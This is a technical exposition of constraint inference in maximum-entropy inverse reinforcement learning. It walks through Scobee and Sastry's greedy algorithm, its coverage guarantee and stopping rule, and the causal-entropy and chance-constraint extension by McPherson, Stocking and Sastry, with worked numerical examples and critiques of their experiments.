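Ziebart's maximum-entropy method includes an algorithm that calculates the expected number of times an agent meets each feature. Constraint inference instead requires the proportion of trajectories that meet each feature at least once, so Scobee and Sastry modify the algorithm's forward pass to calculate it (their Algorithm 1).

The inputs are the nominal MDP, the horizon T and a policy π(a | s, t), which gives the probability of each action in each state at each time. The policy describes how a maximum-entropy agent would behave without added constraints. It comes from the backward pass of Ziebart's method, which works from the end of the trajectory to the start and, for each state, adds up the exponentiated rewards of all possible continuations. In a deterministic MDP, an action's probability is the share of that sum from continuations that begin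 with it.

The forward pass keeps two tables. D(s, t) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t. Hᵢ(s, t) is the probability that the agent is in s at time t and has already met indicator i.

1. Set D(s, 0) to the probability of starting in s, and set every Hᵢ(s, 0) to zero.

2. For each state s, action a and indicator i, calculate the probability that would be new to the indicator if the agent took that action:

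 Δᵢ(s, a, t) = Iᵢ(s, a) × [D(s, t) − Hᵢ(s, t)].

3. Calculate where the agent will be at the next step, using the policy and the transition probabilities:

 D(s′, t+1) = Σ D(s, t) π(a | s, t) P(s′ | s, a), summed over all s and a.

4. Carry the histories forward in the same way, including the new encounters:

 Hᵢ(s′, t+1) = Σ [Hᵢ(s, t) + Δᵢ(s, a, t)] π(a | s, t) P(s′ | s, a).

5. Add up Hᵢ(s′, t+1) over all states s′. The total is the probability that the agent has met indicator i by time t+1.

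6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until time T, and return the totals for every time.

The correction is the subtraction in step 2. D(s, t) includes every trajectory in s at time t, and Hᵢ(s, t) includes those that have already encountered the indicator. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the trajectories encountering it for the first time. Ziebart's version omits this subtraction, so it counts every encounter.

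Suppose 30% of trajectories visit a cell twice, at times 2 and 5, and the rest never go there. At time 2, D is 0.3 and H is 0 for that cell, so the algorithm adds 0.3. At time 5, D is again 0.3, but H is now 0.3 as well, so it adds nothing. The eliminated mass is therefore 0.3, while the expected number of visits is 0.6.

Using the expected count would distort both the evidence for a constraint and the ranking of candidates. Ten demonstrations that avoid the cell are about 35 times as probable if the cell is banned. Replacing the cell's eliminated mass of 0.3 with its expected count of 0.6 would raise that factor to about 9,500. A second cell that half of the trajectories visit once has an eliminated mass of 0.5 and should rank above the first, but it would rank below it because its expected count is also 0.5. Expected counts can also exceed 1, in which case they can't be probabilities.

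The totals at time T are the eliminated masses of all the minimal constraints, and the observer chooses the constraint with the highest total among those consistent with every demonstration. Stocking and colleagues mention that Z(C) could instead be calculated with a backward pass for each candidate, which would require up to 92 passes in the grid world.

### What the pass costs

Step 4 dominates the running time. For each next state, it sums over all states and actions, and it does so for every indicator. Over the whole horizon this takes on the order of

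T × |S|² × |A| × (k + |S| + |A|)

operations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* gives a cost of |S|²(|S| + |A|) both for its own algorithm and for Scobee and Sastry's. That figure omits the horizon, the original features and one factor of |A|, so it is best read as showing how the cost grows with the number of states when the rest stays fixed.

For the grid world, the full count is about 4.8 million operations per time step. In a deterministic MDP, each action leads to only one state, so a program can skip transitions with zero probability. That reduces the count to about 60,000.

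Stocking and colleagues modelled a larger problem, a pendulum whose length can change, with 2,500 states, 15 actions and 100 candidate regions. They report that inference from five demonstrations took about five minutes on a single processor core with unoptimised code.

Memory also becomes a problem if every state is a candidate, because H needs an entry for each combination of state and indicator. For the 300,000 road segments of the Pittsburgh model, that would be at least 90 billion entries at each time step, though many would be zero. At that scale, an observer would have to limit the candidates to a much shorter list of roads or features.

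## Choosing constraints one at a time

A single minimal constraint may leave much of the behaviour unexplained, as the ban on X does on the five-route map. Scobee and Sastry therefore build a set of constraints in rounds, using a procedure they call greedy iterative constraint inference (their Algorithm 2). The observer supplies the nominal MDP, the candidate set, the demonstrations and a threshold d.

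1. Start with an empty set of constraints, Ĉ.
2. Work out how a maximum-entropy agent would behave with Ĉ in force, and use Algorithm 1 to calculate the eliminated mass of every candidate.
3. Among the candidates that no demonstration violates, pick the one with the largest eliminated mass.
4. Calculate how much this candidate would improve the fit between the model and the demonstrations. If the improvement is d or less, stop and return Ĉ without it.
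5. Otherwise, add the candidate to Ĉ and go back to step 2.

The procedure must repeat step 2 in every round because each new ban shifts probability onto the remaining trajectories. A candidate that mattered little at first can become important once the alternative routes are banned, and one that looked important can become superfluous. The procedure never removes a constraint after adding it.

The grid-world run in Scobee's doctoral dissertation, *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), ends with six constraints. With 92 candidates, six successful rounds and a seventh that fails the test require at most 623 scores. Comparing every possible set of six would require scoring about 713 million sets, and the observer would not know in advance that six was the right number.

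### Covering probability mass

Scobee and Sastry justify the shortcut by comparing their task to the maximum coverage problem, a standard problem in computer science. Given a collection of overlapping sets whose elements have weights, the aim is to choose k sets whose union has the largest total weight. An element in several chosen sets counts only once.

In constraint inference, the elements are trajectories, each weighted by its probability in the nominal MDP. Each candidate constraint corresponds to the set of trajectories it forbids. The observer excludes any candidate that a demonstration violates, then looks for the k remaining candidates that together cover the most probability.

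Maximum coverage is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The greedy approach repeatedly picks the set that adds the most uncovered weight. Algorithm 2 does the same, except that it measures each candidate's mass in the constrained MDP instead of the nominal one. This divides all the uncovered weights by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.

Hochbaum and Pathria (1998), in *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum k‐coverage*, show that the greedy choice always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Scobee and Sastry's Theorem 1 applies a version of this bound that depends on the number of rounds. After i rounds, the constraints chosen so far eliminate at least a fraction

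1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i

of the mass that the best set of i constraints would eliminate. The reasoning is short:

1. Let M* be the mass that the best i constraints eliminate together, and suppose the greedy set has so far eliminated a mass of m.
2. The best i constraints must between them cover at least M* − m of the mass that the greedy set has missed. At least one of them therefore covers 1/i of this shortfall or more.
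3. That constraint is available to the observer, so the next greedy choice gains at least as much. The shortfall after the choice is at most (i − 1)/i times what it was before.
4. The shortfall starts at M*. After i rounds it is at most ((i − 1)/i)^i times M*.

The first choice is always optimal. Two choices are guaranteed to achieve at least 75% of the best possible coverage. The guarantee falls to about 70% for three constraints and 65% for ten, and it approaches 63% as the number grows. No fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% for coverage problems in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

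Hochbaum and Pathria also show that if each round picks a candidate whose gain is at least a fraction q of the largest available, the total coverage is at least 1 − e^(−q) of the optimum. An observer who estimates eliminated masses accurately enough to guarantee q = 0.9 would therefore achieve at least 59% of the optimal coverage. Their second result is that the greedy approach covers everything with a number of sets within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. In constraint inference, the extra sets are extra prohibitions, some of which may be false constraints, meaning constraints that the demonstrator was not under.

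### When two bans empty a state

The comparison with coverage works only if two constraints together forbid exactly the trajectories that at least one of them forbids alone. Empty states, which have no permitted actions, might seem to break this condition. For example, a T-junction might allow only left and right turns, and the candidate constraints might include a ban on each. Either ban alone leaves the junction usable, but together they leave it empty. The observer then deletes every action that leads into the junction, which neither ban alone would require.

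The condition still holds for almost all trajectories. In Scobee's definition, a trajectory has an action for every state it visits, including the last. Any trajectory that visits the junction therefore turns left or right there, and one of the two bans already forbids that turn. The same argument applies to a road that leads only to the junction, since a driver on it will have to make one of the banned turns.

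The exception is a trajectory whose final action leads into the emptied state. It ends before the driver has to turn, so neither ban alone forbids it, but the two together do. Scobee and Sastry prove their theorem by analogy with the coverage result and don't discuss this case. If such trajectories had most of the probability, the guarantee could fail, because neither ban would seem worth adding first. They should have very little probability when the horizon is long enough for nearly every trip to finish at its destination, where the last action is to stay put.

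### The five routes, round by round

As before, the exponentiated rewards are 5, 5, 4, 4 and 2, and all ten recorded trips use route 5. Place X lies on routes 1 and 2, Y on routes 1 and 3, and W on routes 2 and 4.

In the first round, a ban on X has an eliminated mass of 0.5, compared with 0.45 each for Y and W, so the observer adds X. Routes 3, 4 and 5 remain, with a combined weight of 10. A ban on Y would now remove only route 3 and a ban on W only route 4, so each has an eliminated mass of 0.4. In the table, the observer breaks this tie in favour of Y, but the numbers would be the same with W.

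| Round | Ban added | Routes left | Z | Share of current mass eliminated | Nominal mass eliminated so far | Likelihood of ten trips, relative to no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,024 |
| 2 | Y | 4, 5 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | about 169,000 |
| 3 | W | 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 10 billion |

After two rounds, the bans on X and Y eliminate 0.7 of the nominal mass, while the best pair, Y and W, eliminates 0.9. The ratio is 0.78, just above the guaranteed 0.75. At β = 0, where all five routes are equally likely, the three bans tie in the first round. If the observer chooses X, two rounds eliminate 0.6 of the mass, exactly 75% of the 0.8 that the best pair would eliminate. The bound for two constraints therefore can't be improved.

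The third round closes route 4 and brings the total to 0.9. The observer now predicts the driver's behaviour perfectly, but it has inferred three bans when two would be enough. If the bans in force are those on Y and W, the ban on X is a false constraint. It does no harm to predictions for this journey, but if the driver's next job is a delivery to X, the observer will wrongly predict that the driver can't go there.

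Algorithm 2 does not check the final set for redundant constraints. Such a check could detect that X is redundant, because removing X leaves Z at 2, whereas removing Y or W raises it to 6.

Another option is to score pairs of constraints from the start, which would find Y and W immediately. The grid world has 4,186 pairs of minimal constraints, which is manageable, but more than 125,000 triples.

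### A guarantee about mass, not likelihood

The greedy pair, which bans X and Y, eliminates 78% as much mass as the best pair, which bans Y and W, but its likelihood is much lower because likelihood depends on the mass that remains. The greedy pair leaves 0.3 of the nominal mass, and the best pair leaves 0.1. A trip by route 5 therefore has a probability of one third under the greedy pair and 1 under the best pair. Over ten trips, this makes the record 3^10, or 59,049, times less likely under the greedy pair.

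This comparison gets worse as route 5 becomes less attractive. As the route's weight approaches zero, the ratio of eliminated masses stays at 0.78, because both pairs of bans leave that route open. But the greedy pair also leaves route 4 open, so the likelihood of each trip under the greedy pair, relative to the best pair, approaches zero. Theorem 1 therefore gives no lower bound on the likelihood, even though the method eliminates mass in order to maximize likelihood.

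The benchmark in the theorem is also the set with the greatest coverage, which may not match the agent's true constraints. An observer with unlimited computing power could solve the coverage problem exactly and still infer false constraints from a few demonstrations. How often an observer infers false constraints depends largely on when it stops adding them.

### The stopping rule

If nothing stopped it, the procedure would come close to forbidding everything the demonstrations never touch. Scobee and Sastry reject a stopping rule based on the probability of the whole record, because that probability shrinks with every additional demonstration, even when each one is equally probable. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

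D(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(ξ) ln[P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ)].

P_D(ξ) is the fraction of the demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ, and P_C(ξ) is the probability of ξ under the model with constraints C. The divergence between the two distributions is zero when they are identical. The observer accepts a new constraint only if it reduces the divergence by more than the threshold d.

For deterministic dynamics, this rule turns out to be very simple. Replacing P_C(ξ) with exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) gives

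D(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(ξ) ln P_D(ξ) − Σ P_D(ξ) R(ξ) + ln Z(C).

The first two terms depend only on the demonstrations and the reward, so a new constraint affects only the third. If the constraint eliminates a share p of the current mass, it multiplies Z by 1 − p. The divergence therefore falls by

−ln(1 − p).

A threshold on this fall is equivalent to a threshold on p. Scobee and Sastry use d = 0.1, so a constraint must eliminate more than 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, of the current mass. As with the ranking, the demonstrations matter here only because they rule out candidates.

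The share is measured against the mass that earlier bans have left, so later constraints can pass by eliminating less of the original total. Once the bans on X and Y have eliminated 0.7 of the mass on the five-route map, a further ban needs to eliminate only about 0.029 of the original total. A false constraint accepted in an early round can therefore help others pass later.

The size of the candidate constraints also matters. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes the greedy strategy as adding state-action pairs, which are smaller units than Scobee and Sastry's minimal constraints. If 20% of trajectories visit a cell once and leave it by each of eight moves equally often, banning the cell reduces the divergence by 0.22 and passes the stopping test. Banning one move from the cell eliminates only 2.5% of the probability mass and fails. If all the observer's candidates were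 single state-action pairs and none did better, the procedure would stop immediately without inferring any constraints.

### The number of demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry count it as an advantage that the rule doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations N. But that number determines how likely a permitted option is to go unused by chance. If the current model describes the agent correctly, N independent demonstrations will all avoid a permitted candidate of mass p with probability (1 − p)^N. For a candidate exactly at the threshold d = 0.1, this is

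exp(−0.1N).

With ten demonstrations, the probability that a permitted candidate with this mass goes unvisited is 0.37, so it would often look like a constraint. With 100 demonstrations, the probability is about 0.00005. If all 92 candidates in the grid world were permitted and had this mass, an average of about 34 would go unvisited in ten demonstrations and 0.004 in 100 demonstrations.

The same effect appears on the five-route map when the driver is under no constraint. Every route misses at least one of the three places, so after a single trip at least one ban fits the record. Each ban eliminates at least 0.45 of the nominal mass, far above the threshold of 0.1, so the observer is certain to infer a false constraint. The chance that the driver has missed at least one place falls to about 40% after three trips and 0.6% after ten, by which point the same threshold rarely leads to a false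 constraint.

With a lot of data, a fixed threshold causes the opposite error: it rejects real constraints. A real constraint that eliminates 5% of the probability mass falls below the threshold however many demonstrations there are. But if the eliminated behavior were actually permitted, the chance that 1,000 demonstrations would all avoid it would be about 5 in 10^23.

The observer could instead let the threshold fall as demonstrations accumulate. To keep the chance of a false match for any one candidate at or below ε, the threshold should be

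d = ln(1/ε) / N.

With ε = 0.01 and ten demonstrations, d must be 0.46, so the mass must be at least 37%. With a hundred demonstrations, d must be 0.046 and the mass at least 4.5%. ε has to be smaller when there are many candidates, because each one is another chance for a coincidence.

The penalised likelihood in the previous section subtracted α for each constraint, so a ban was worth adding if −N ln(1 − p) exceeded α. The KL rule applies the same test to each new ban, with α = Nd. At d = 0.1, the implied prior makes each extra ban about 2.7 times less probable with ten demonstrations and about 22,000 times less probable with 100. Planning to record more trips seems no reason to expect fewer bans. A fixed prior would keep α constant, and the threshold on the divergence would fall in proportion to 1/N.

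### Gains that grow again

Algorithm 2 stops at the first constraint that fails the test, which is not always safe because a later constraint can reduce the divergence by more. The eliminated mass, measured in the nominal MDP, never increases from round to round. But the reduction in divergence depends on the share of the remaining mass that a constraint eliminates, and that share can grow as the remaining mass shrinks. On the five-route map, the three bans eliminate masses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and reduce the divergence by 0.69, 0.51 and 1.10.

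With d = 0.6, the observer would accept X, reject Y and stop before reaching the largest gain. It would therefore infer one false constraint and miss both real ones. With d below 0.51 it would infer all three constraints, and with d at 0.7 or above it would infer none. No value of d would lead it to infer only Y and W, which is the correct answer.

A grid-world test in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* shows how hard it can be to use gains in likelihood to decide when to stop adding constraints. The test applied the same one-at-a-time procedure to 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where moves sometimes slipped. The first three constraints raised the likelihood drastically, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. Stopping there would have missed the fifth constraint, which was still a true one. The sixth was false and lay on the boundary of the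 area the demonstrations covered, while true constraints farther out remained undetected.

### The simulated grid world

Scobee and Sastry first tested the procedure on their 9-by-9 grid world. The true MDP contained state, action and feature constraints, and the nominal MDP had none.

With 100 demonstrations sampled from the true MDP and d = 0.1, Algorithm 2 selected a feature constraint in the first round, an action constraint in the second and state constraints in the next four. All six matched the true MDP, but the algorithm missed the ban on moves up and to the left.

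Because all the candidate constraints are compared on a common scale, the observer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to look for forbidden places, moves or properties. A ban on a feature can close several cells at once, so if it is consistent with the demonstrations, it may be selected before a ban on any one of those cells.

Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, with ten independent draws of demonstrations for each combination. They measured the false positive rate, which is the share of selected constraints that were not in the true MDP. This rate rose with lower thresholds and fell with more demonstrations, as the calculation above would predict. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the demonstrations very closely even though many of its constraints were false. They chose a threshold of 0.1 because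 it gave a fairly low divergence and, with enough demonstrations, few false positives.

They also report that the divergence between the model and the demonstrations fell as the number of demonstrations grew. This is weaker evidence of better inference than it appears, because part of the drop may come from the term Σ P_D ln P_D in the formula for the divergence. That term equals −ln N if all N demonstrations are different, so going from ten different trajectories to 100 lowers the divergence by 2.3, even if the model and the average reward stay the same. The effect is smaller in a small grid, where some demonstrations will repeat.

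The false positive rate ignores the constraints that the observer misses, so a procedure that found one true constraint and stopped would score zero, the best possible rate. The ten draws varied only the demonstrations, while the grid and its constraints stayed the same. The simulated agents also behaved exactly as the maximum-entropy model assumes, with the reward that the observer believed they had. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover several kinds of constraint when its assumptions hold, but people may not satisfy those assumptions.

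### People walking round an obstacle

In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Scobee and Sastry kept the threshold of 0.1 from the grid world, so it was based on simulated data and not on the walks. This makes the second experiment the more independent of the two tests.

The procedure found the obstacle but marked only some of its cells. With those cells banned, the model already predicted that people would rarely enter the others, so banning the others too would have eliminated too little additional probability mass. The gaps hardly matter for predicting walks between the same two points, but they could matter for a robot with a different start and goal, because its best path might go through an unmarked part of the obstacle.

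Lowering the threshold would have filled in more of the obstacle, but Scobee and Sastry warn that it could also have added more spurious cells. The method had already marked three cells of open floor as constraints.

In his dissertation, Scobee compares the model's predictions under the inferred constraints with those under the true ones. With the inferred constraints, including the three spurious cells, more of the predicted walks pass to the left of the obstacle, and the predictions match the volunteers' walks better. Scobee suggests that some bias missing from the model may have influenced the walkers. For instance, people may have preferred to pass on one side, which a reward based on distance would not capture. The observer could choose only bans on cells, so such a preference would show up as banned cells on the less popular side.

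The better match doesn't establish this, however. The procedure selects bans because they raise the probability of the recorded walks, so it will tend to fit those walks better than the true constraints do, whether or not the walkers had any bias. The walks could also have missed some permitted cells by chance, since sixteen independent walks would all miss a given permitted cell at the threshold with a probability of about 0.2, and a floor has many cells.

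Walks by other volunteers past the same obstacle would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the first group missed the three cells by chance, the new walkers should cross them about as often as the model with the true constraints predicts. If people prefer the left side, the new walkers should mostly avoid those cells too, though a few would probably cross one and show that nothing forbids it.

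## When outcomes are partly random

Scobee and Sastry's likelihood holds exactly only if every action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, the simplest extension is to multiply each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the chance that the environment would produce it:

P(ξ) ∝ [∏ₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] exp(R(ξ)).

Scobee and Sastry expect their method to remain a good approximation if the random outcomes have little effect on the agent's behaviour and on the partition function. They left the general case to future work. The approximation can fail badly because the formula treats favourable random outcomes as something the agent can choose.

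### Luck counted as choice

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action, which pays 0, and a risky action, which pays 4 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The risky action pays −0.5 on average, so a sensible agent would usually decline it. The trajectory-level formula gives a different answer:

| Trajectory | Chance, given the action | exp(reward) | Weight | Probability under the formula |
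|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Risky, good outcome | 0.1 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 0.80 |
| Risky, bad outcome | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

According to the formula, the agent takes the risky action 85% of the time and wins the prize in 80% of runs. But even an agent that always took the risky action would win only 10% of the time. As *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out, a maximum-entropy distribution over whole paths may not split into a policy and the true dynamics.

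*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) traces the error to a hidden assumption that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. In the example, the agent can in effect choose the good outcome at a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3. Subtracting this from the prize leaves 1.7, which is more than the safe action's 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "optimism bias" and illustrates it with a lottery, where buying a ticket looks like an excellent plan if one considers only the people who won.

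The size of the possible loss barely affects the prediction. If the bad outcome paid −1,000 instead of −1, the predicted share of risky actions would fall only from 85.3% to 84.5%. Assuming a more rational agent makes the prediction worse: doubling β raises the share to 99.7%. An observer who uses this formula will therefore be very surprised when a careful agent avoids a dangerous gamble, and will tend to conclude that something forbids it.

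### Maximum causal entropy

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, by McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, replaces the trajectory-level formula with maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart developed to extend the maximum-entropy model to random dynamics.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy of a whole trajectory has two parts. One comes from the agent's choice of actions and the other from the environment's choice of outcomes. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes as a "bonus entropy". Causal entropy keeps only the agent's part:

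H = E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

"Causal" means that each action can depend only on what the agent has already observed. For example, a driver can respond to the ice they are on, but not to a skid that hasn't happened yet.

The resulting policy comes from a soft Bellman recursion, which finds the value of each state by working backwards from the last time step:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), summed over next states s′

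Vₜ(s) = log Σ exp(Qₜ(s, a)), summed over permitted actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)) for permitted actions, and 0 for the rest.

Q is the value of taking an action, and V is the value of being in a state. An ordinary Bellman recursion sets V to the largest Q. The soft version sets V to the logarithm of a sum, so better actions are more likely but not certain.

The two models differ in the first line. The causal-entropy model averages the values of the possible next states, whereas the trajectory-level model uses log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(Vₜ₊₁(s′)), which a single very good outcome can dominate. This quantity is never smaller than the average and equals it only if all the possible outcomes have the same value. In a deterministic MDP each action has one outcome, so the models agree, and exp(V₀) at the starting state is the partition function Z.

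In the example, Q is 0 for the safe action and −0.5 for the risky one, so the agent now takes the risky action with probability 0.607/1.607, or 38%. When the agent chooses the safe action, the evidence for a ban on the risky one is the amount by which the ban would raise the log-likelihood of that choice. This is 0.47 nats (natural-log units) under causal entropy and 1.92 under the trajectory-level formula. After ten safe choices, the record is about 115 times as probable with a ban as without one under causal entropy, and about 209 million times as probable under the trajectory-level formula.

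The trajectory-level formula can also understate the evidence for a real ban. If the agent takes the risky action every time because the safe one is forbidden, each choice should count as 0.97 nats of evidence for that ban. The formula gives only 0.16 nats, because it predicts that the agent would probably take the risky action even without the ban.

Causal entropy still assumes that the agent weighs outcomes by their true probabilities. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry suggest that a model of human attitudes to risk might suit experts better. If the prize were 14 instead of 4, the gamble would be worth 0.5 on average, but a risk-averse person might still refuse it. Under the causal entropy model, ten refusals would be about 17,000 times as probable with a ban on the gamble as without one, even though no ban existed.

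### Records with the failures removed

Even with a better model of choice, the observer must decide what a ban means when the agent can't fully control where it goes. In a deterministic MDP, the observer deletes any action that leads to an empty state, meaning one with no permitted actions. Deleting every action that has some chance of leading to an empty state would be far too strict. On a grid where any move can slip in any direction, banning one cell would empty all its neighbours, then their neighbours, and eventually the whole grid.

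In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry suggest a treatment that rests on how people select demonstrations. They assume that whoever supplied the demonstrations chose runs that obeyed the constraints, so any run that slipped into an empty state is missing from the record. If action a in state s leads to an empty state with probability p(s, a), the remaining outcomes will appear in the record with probabilities

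P_C(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) / (1 − p(s, a)).

Dangerous actions will also be rarer in the record than in the agent's actual behaviour:

π_C(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) (1 − p(s, a)).

Suppose an agent can pass a drop by a safe, wide path or by a ledge with a 20% chance of falling. If it takes each path half the time, about 50 of 100 runs will use the ledge, and about ten of those will end in a fall. If those ten are discarded, the ledge accounts for 40 of the remaining 90 runs, or 44%, and it looks perfectly safe in the record. Scobee and Sastry stress that the adjusted probabilities describe only this apparent behaviour, while the real dynamics stay the same.

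The treatment suits its purpose only if someone has filtered out the runs with accidents. A camera that records every passer-by also records the falls, and even one fall would keep the method from inferring that the drop is forbidden.

Even for filtered records, the correction covers only the next step, but discarding a run also removes all its earlier choices. Suppose the ledge takes ten steps to cross, each with a 5% chance of falling. Only 60% of the agents who set out along it will finish, so about 37% of the surviving runs will have crossed the ledge. Scobee and Sastry's formula predicts 49% at the fork because it includes only the first step's risk.

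The correction also describes a filter rather than a cautious agent. In the one-step ledge example, banning the drop raises the predicted probability of the wide path from 50% to 56%. If ten recorded runs all take that path, the ban makes them only about 2.9 times as probable. The correction can't represent an obvious explanation for these runs, that the agent stays off the ledge because it might fall.

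### Limits on the chance of entering

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry make that explanation available with chance constraints. A chance constraint limits the probability of entering a state at the next step. For each forbidden state x, the agent may take an action only if

P(sₜ₊₁ = x | sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ψ(x).

Setting ψ(x) to 0 bans every action that could lead to x, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint. Bans on actions remain absolute because the agent fully controls which action it takes.

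With ψ set to 0.1 for the drop, the agent is not allowed to use the ledge. The predicted probability that it takes the wide path rises from 50% to 100%, so ten runs along that path are 1,024 times as probable with the constraint as without it.

A chance constraint applies to what the agent attempts, so an unlucky slip is not a violation. Suppose each of 100 runs includes five moves past the same forbidden cell, each with a 1.4% chance of slipping into it. About seven runs will enter the cell by accident, and the probability that none will is less than 1 in 1,000. Under a hard constraint, any one of those accidents would rule out a ban on the cell, even though the agent never tried to enter it.

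The limit covers only one step, so it is weaker than it may sound. An agent that takes ten actions, each with a 25% chance of entering x, obeys a limit of ψ(x) = 0.25 but has a 94% chance of entering x at least once. The limit also applies to each forbidden state separately, so it permits an action with a 25% chance of landing in each of three forbidden states, although that action has a 75% chance of landing in one of them.

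Another option is to limit the expected cost over a whole run. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Gaurav and colleagues that infers costs subject to such a limit, with a threshold ε above zero to allow for accidents in the demonstrations. The limit controls the total risk, but an agent can offset one very dangerous move by being careful elsewhere.

### Scoring constraints with a ratio of values

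To compare candidates, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry calculate how much each one lowers the value of a state. Let C₀ be the constraints already chosen and C₊ the same set with one addition. The ratio is

Fₜ(s) = exp(Vₜ(s) under C₊) / exp(Vₜ(s) under C₀).

F lies between 0 and 1 because removing actions can't raise V. In a deterministic MDP, F at the starting state equals Z(C₊)/Z(C₀), or 1 minus the eliminated mass. The observer therefore looks for the candidate constraint with the smallest F at the starting state, among those that no demonstration violates.

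Their Theorem 4.1 gives a way to calculate F without solving the whole problem again for C₊:

Fₜ(s) = Σ π₀(a | s) exp[ Σ P(s′ | s, a) log Fₜ₊₁(s′) ].

The outer sum runs over the actions that C₊ permits, the inner sum runs over next states, and π₀ is the policy under C₀. The calculation goes backwards:

1. Set F to 1 in every state at the horizon, where there are no more choices to restrict.
2. For each state and action one step earlier, average log F over the possible next states and exponentiate the result.
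3. Multiply by the probability of the action under π₀, and add up the results for the actions that C₊ permits.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the start.

This can run alongside the soft Bellman recursion for C₀, so one backward pass replaces Scobee and Sastry's backward and forward passes. The method then adds the selected candidate to C₀ for the next round. Its stated computational complexity is no higher than that of the deterministic method, and doubling the number of states makes the calculation take up to eight times as long.

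F at the start is an imperfect score because the factor by which a new constraint raises a single demonstration's likelihood also depends on which states the agent happened to reach. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry treat this factor as 1/F for every demonstration. The log-probability of each action includes the average value of the possible next states. On average, this cancels the value of the state the agent actually reaches, but in a single run it may not. Gleave and Toyer note that a finite set of demonstrations may not follow the transition probabilities exactly, though they consider the cancellation a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

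Adding a random traffic signal to the five-route map shows what can go wrong. Suppose the signal sends the driver with equal probability to the five-route junction or to a bypass with no turnings. At the junction, a ban on place X has an F of 0.5. On the bypass its F is 1, because the ban rules out nothing there. At the start, F is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71, so each trip appears to favour the ban by a factor of 1.41. Ten recorded trips that all take the bypass provide no evidence about X, because the driver never had the chance to go there, but the calculation makes the ban appear 32 times better supported than no ban. If the driver instead reaches the junction all ten times and always takes route 5, the correct factor is 1,024, as before.

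The remedy takes little extra computation, because the recursion has already produced F for every state and time. At each recorded step, the correct factor is exp[ Σ P(s′ | s, a) log Fₜ₊₁(s′) ] / Fₜ(s), where s and a are the recorded state and action. Multiplying these factors along a run gives 1 for a trip by the bypass and 2 for a trip by route 5. The score then depends on the demonstrations, whereas scoring by F at the start uses them only to rule out candidates.

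### Reading the risk limit from the record

The observer must also choose ψ for each candidate state. Lowering ψ can only remove actions, so it never raises F. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry therefore choose the lowest value consistent with all the demonstrations, which is the highest probability of entering the state among the recorded actions.

Suppose there is also a middle path past the drop, with a 5% chance of falling. If the agent sometimes takes the middle path but never the ledge, the rule sets ψ to 0.05, though the agent's real limit could be anything from 5% to just under 20%. Estimating a speed limit from the fastest car observed has the same bias. If every driver obeys the limit, the estimate can't exceed it, and the estimate rises towards the limit as more cars pass. An observer with few demonstrations will therefore tend to see experts as more cautious than they are.

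The rule has a lower bound, to keep it from leaving the agent with nothing to do:

Ψ(x) = max over s of [ min over a of P(x | s, a) ],

where s ranges over the states from which some action can lead to x. For each such state, the inner minimum is the risk of the safest action. The bound is the largest of these minimum risks, and ψ(x) may not go below it.

One dangerous spot can therefore loosen the limit everywhere. If every action on an icy patch beside the drop has at least a 30% chance of causing a fall, ψ must be at least 0.3. The ledge, where the chance of falling is 20%, is then permitted, even if the agent always avoids it and never goes near the ice.

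The bound also applies to only one forbidden state at a time. If one exit from a junction risks a fall into state A and the only other exit risks a fall into state B, low limits on both states can still leave the junction without a permitted action. V is then minus infinity there, and so is the value of any action with a tiny chance of leading to the junction. If the agent can't avoid that chance, F falls to zero at the start. Ranking combinations by smallest F would put this one first, although it leaves the agent with no permitted way to behave.

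### The slippery grid

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry tested their algorithm on the slippery grid mentioned in the previous section. The agent could move in eight directions, and each move had a 0.1 chance of slipping in one of the other seven directions instead. The 100 demonstrations came from an agent that followed the causal-entropy model, and ψ was 0.25 for every true and candidate constraint on a cell.

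Given the choice of ψ, the experiment did not test the paper's rule for estimating it. Away from the edges of the grid, a move reaches its target cell with probability 0.9 and each other neighbour with probability 0.1/7, or about 1.4%. Any ψ between these two probabilities forbids aiming at a cell but allows slipping into it.

According to the paper's text, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth round. Only the figure caption mentions that the sixth selection was false and that some constraints remained undetected. The two accounts are consistent only if "the true constraints" means those the demonstrations could reveal.

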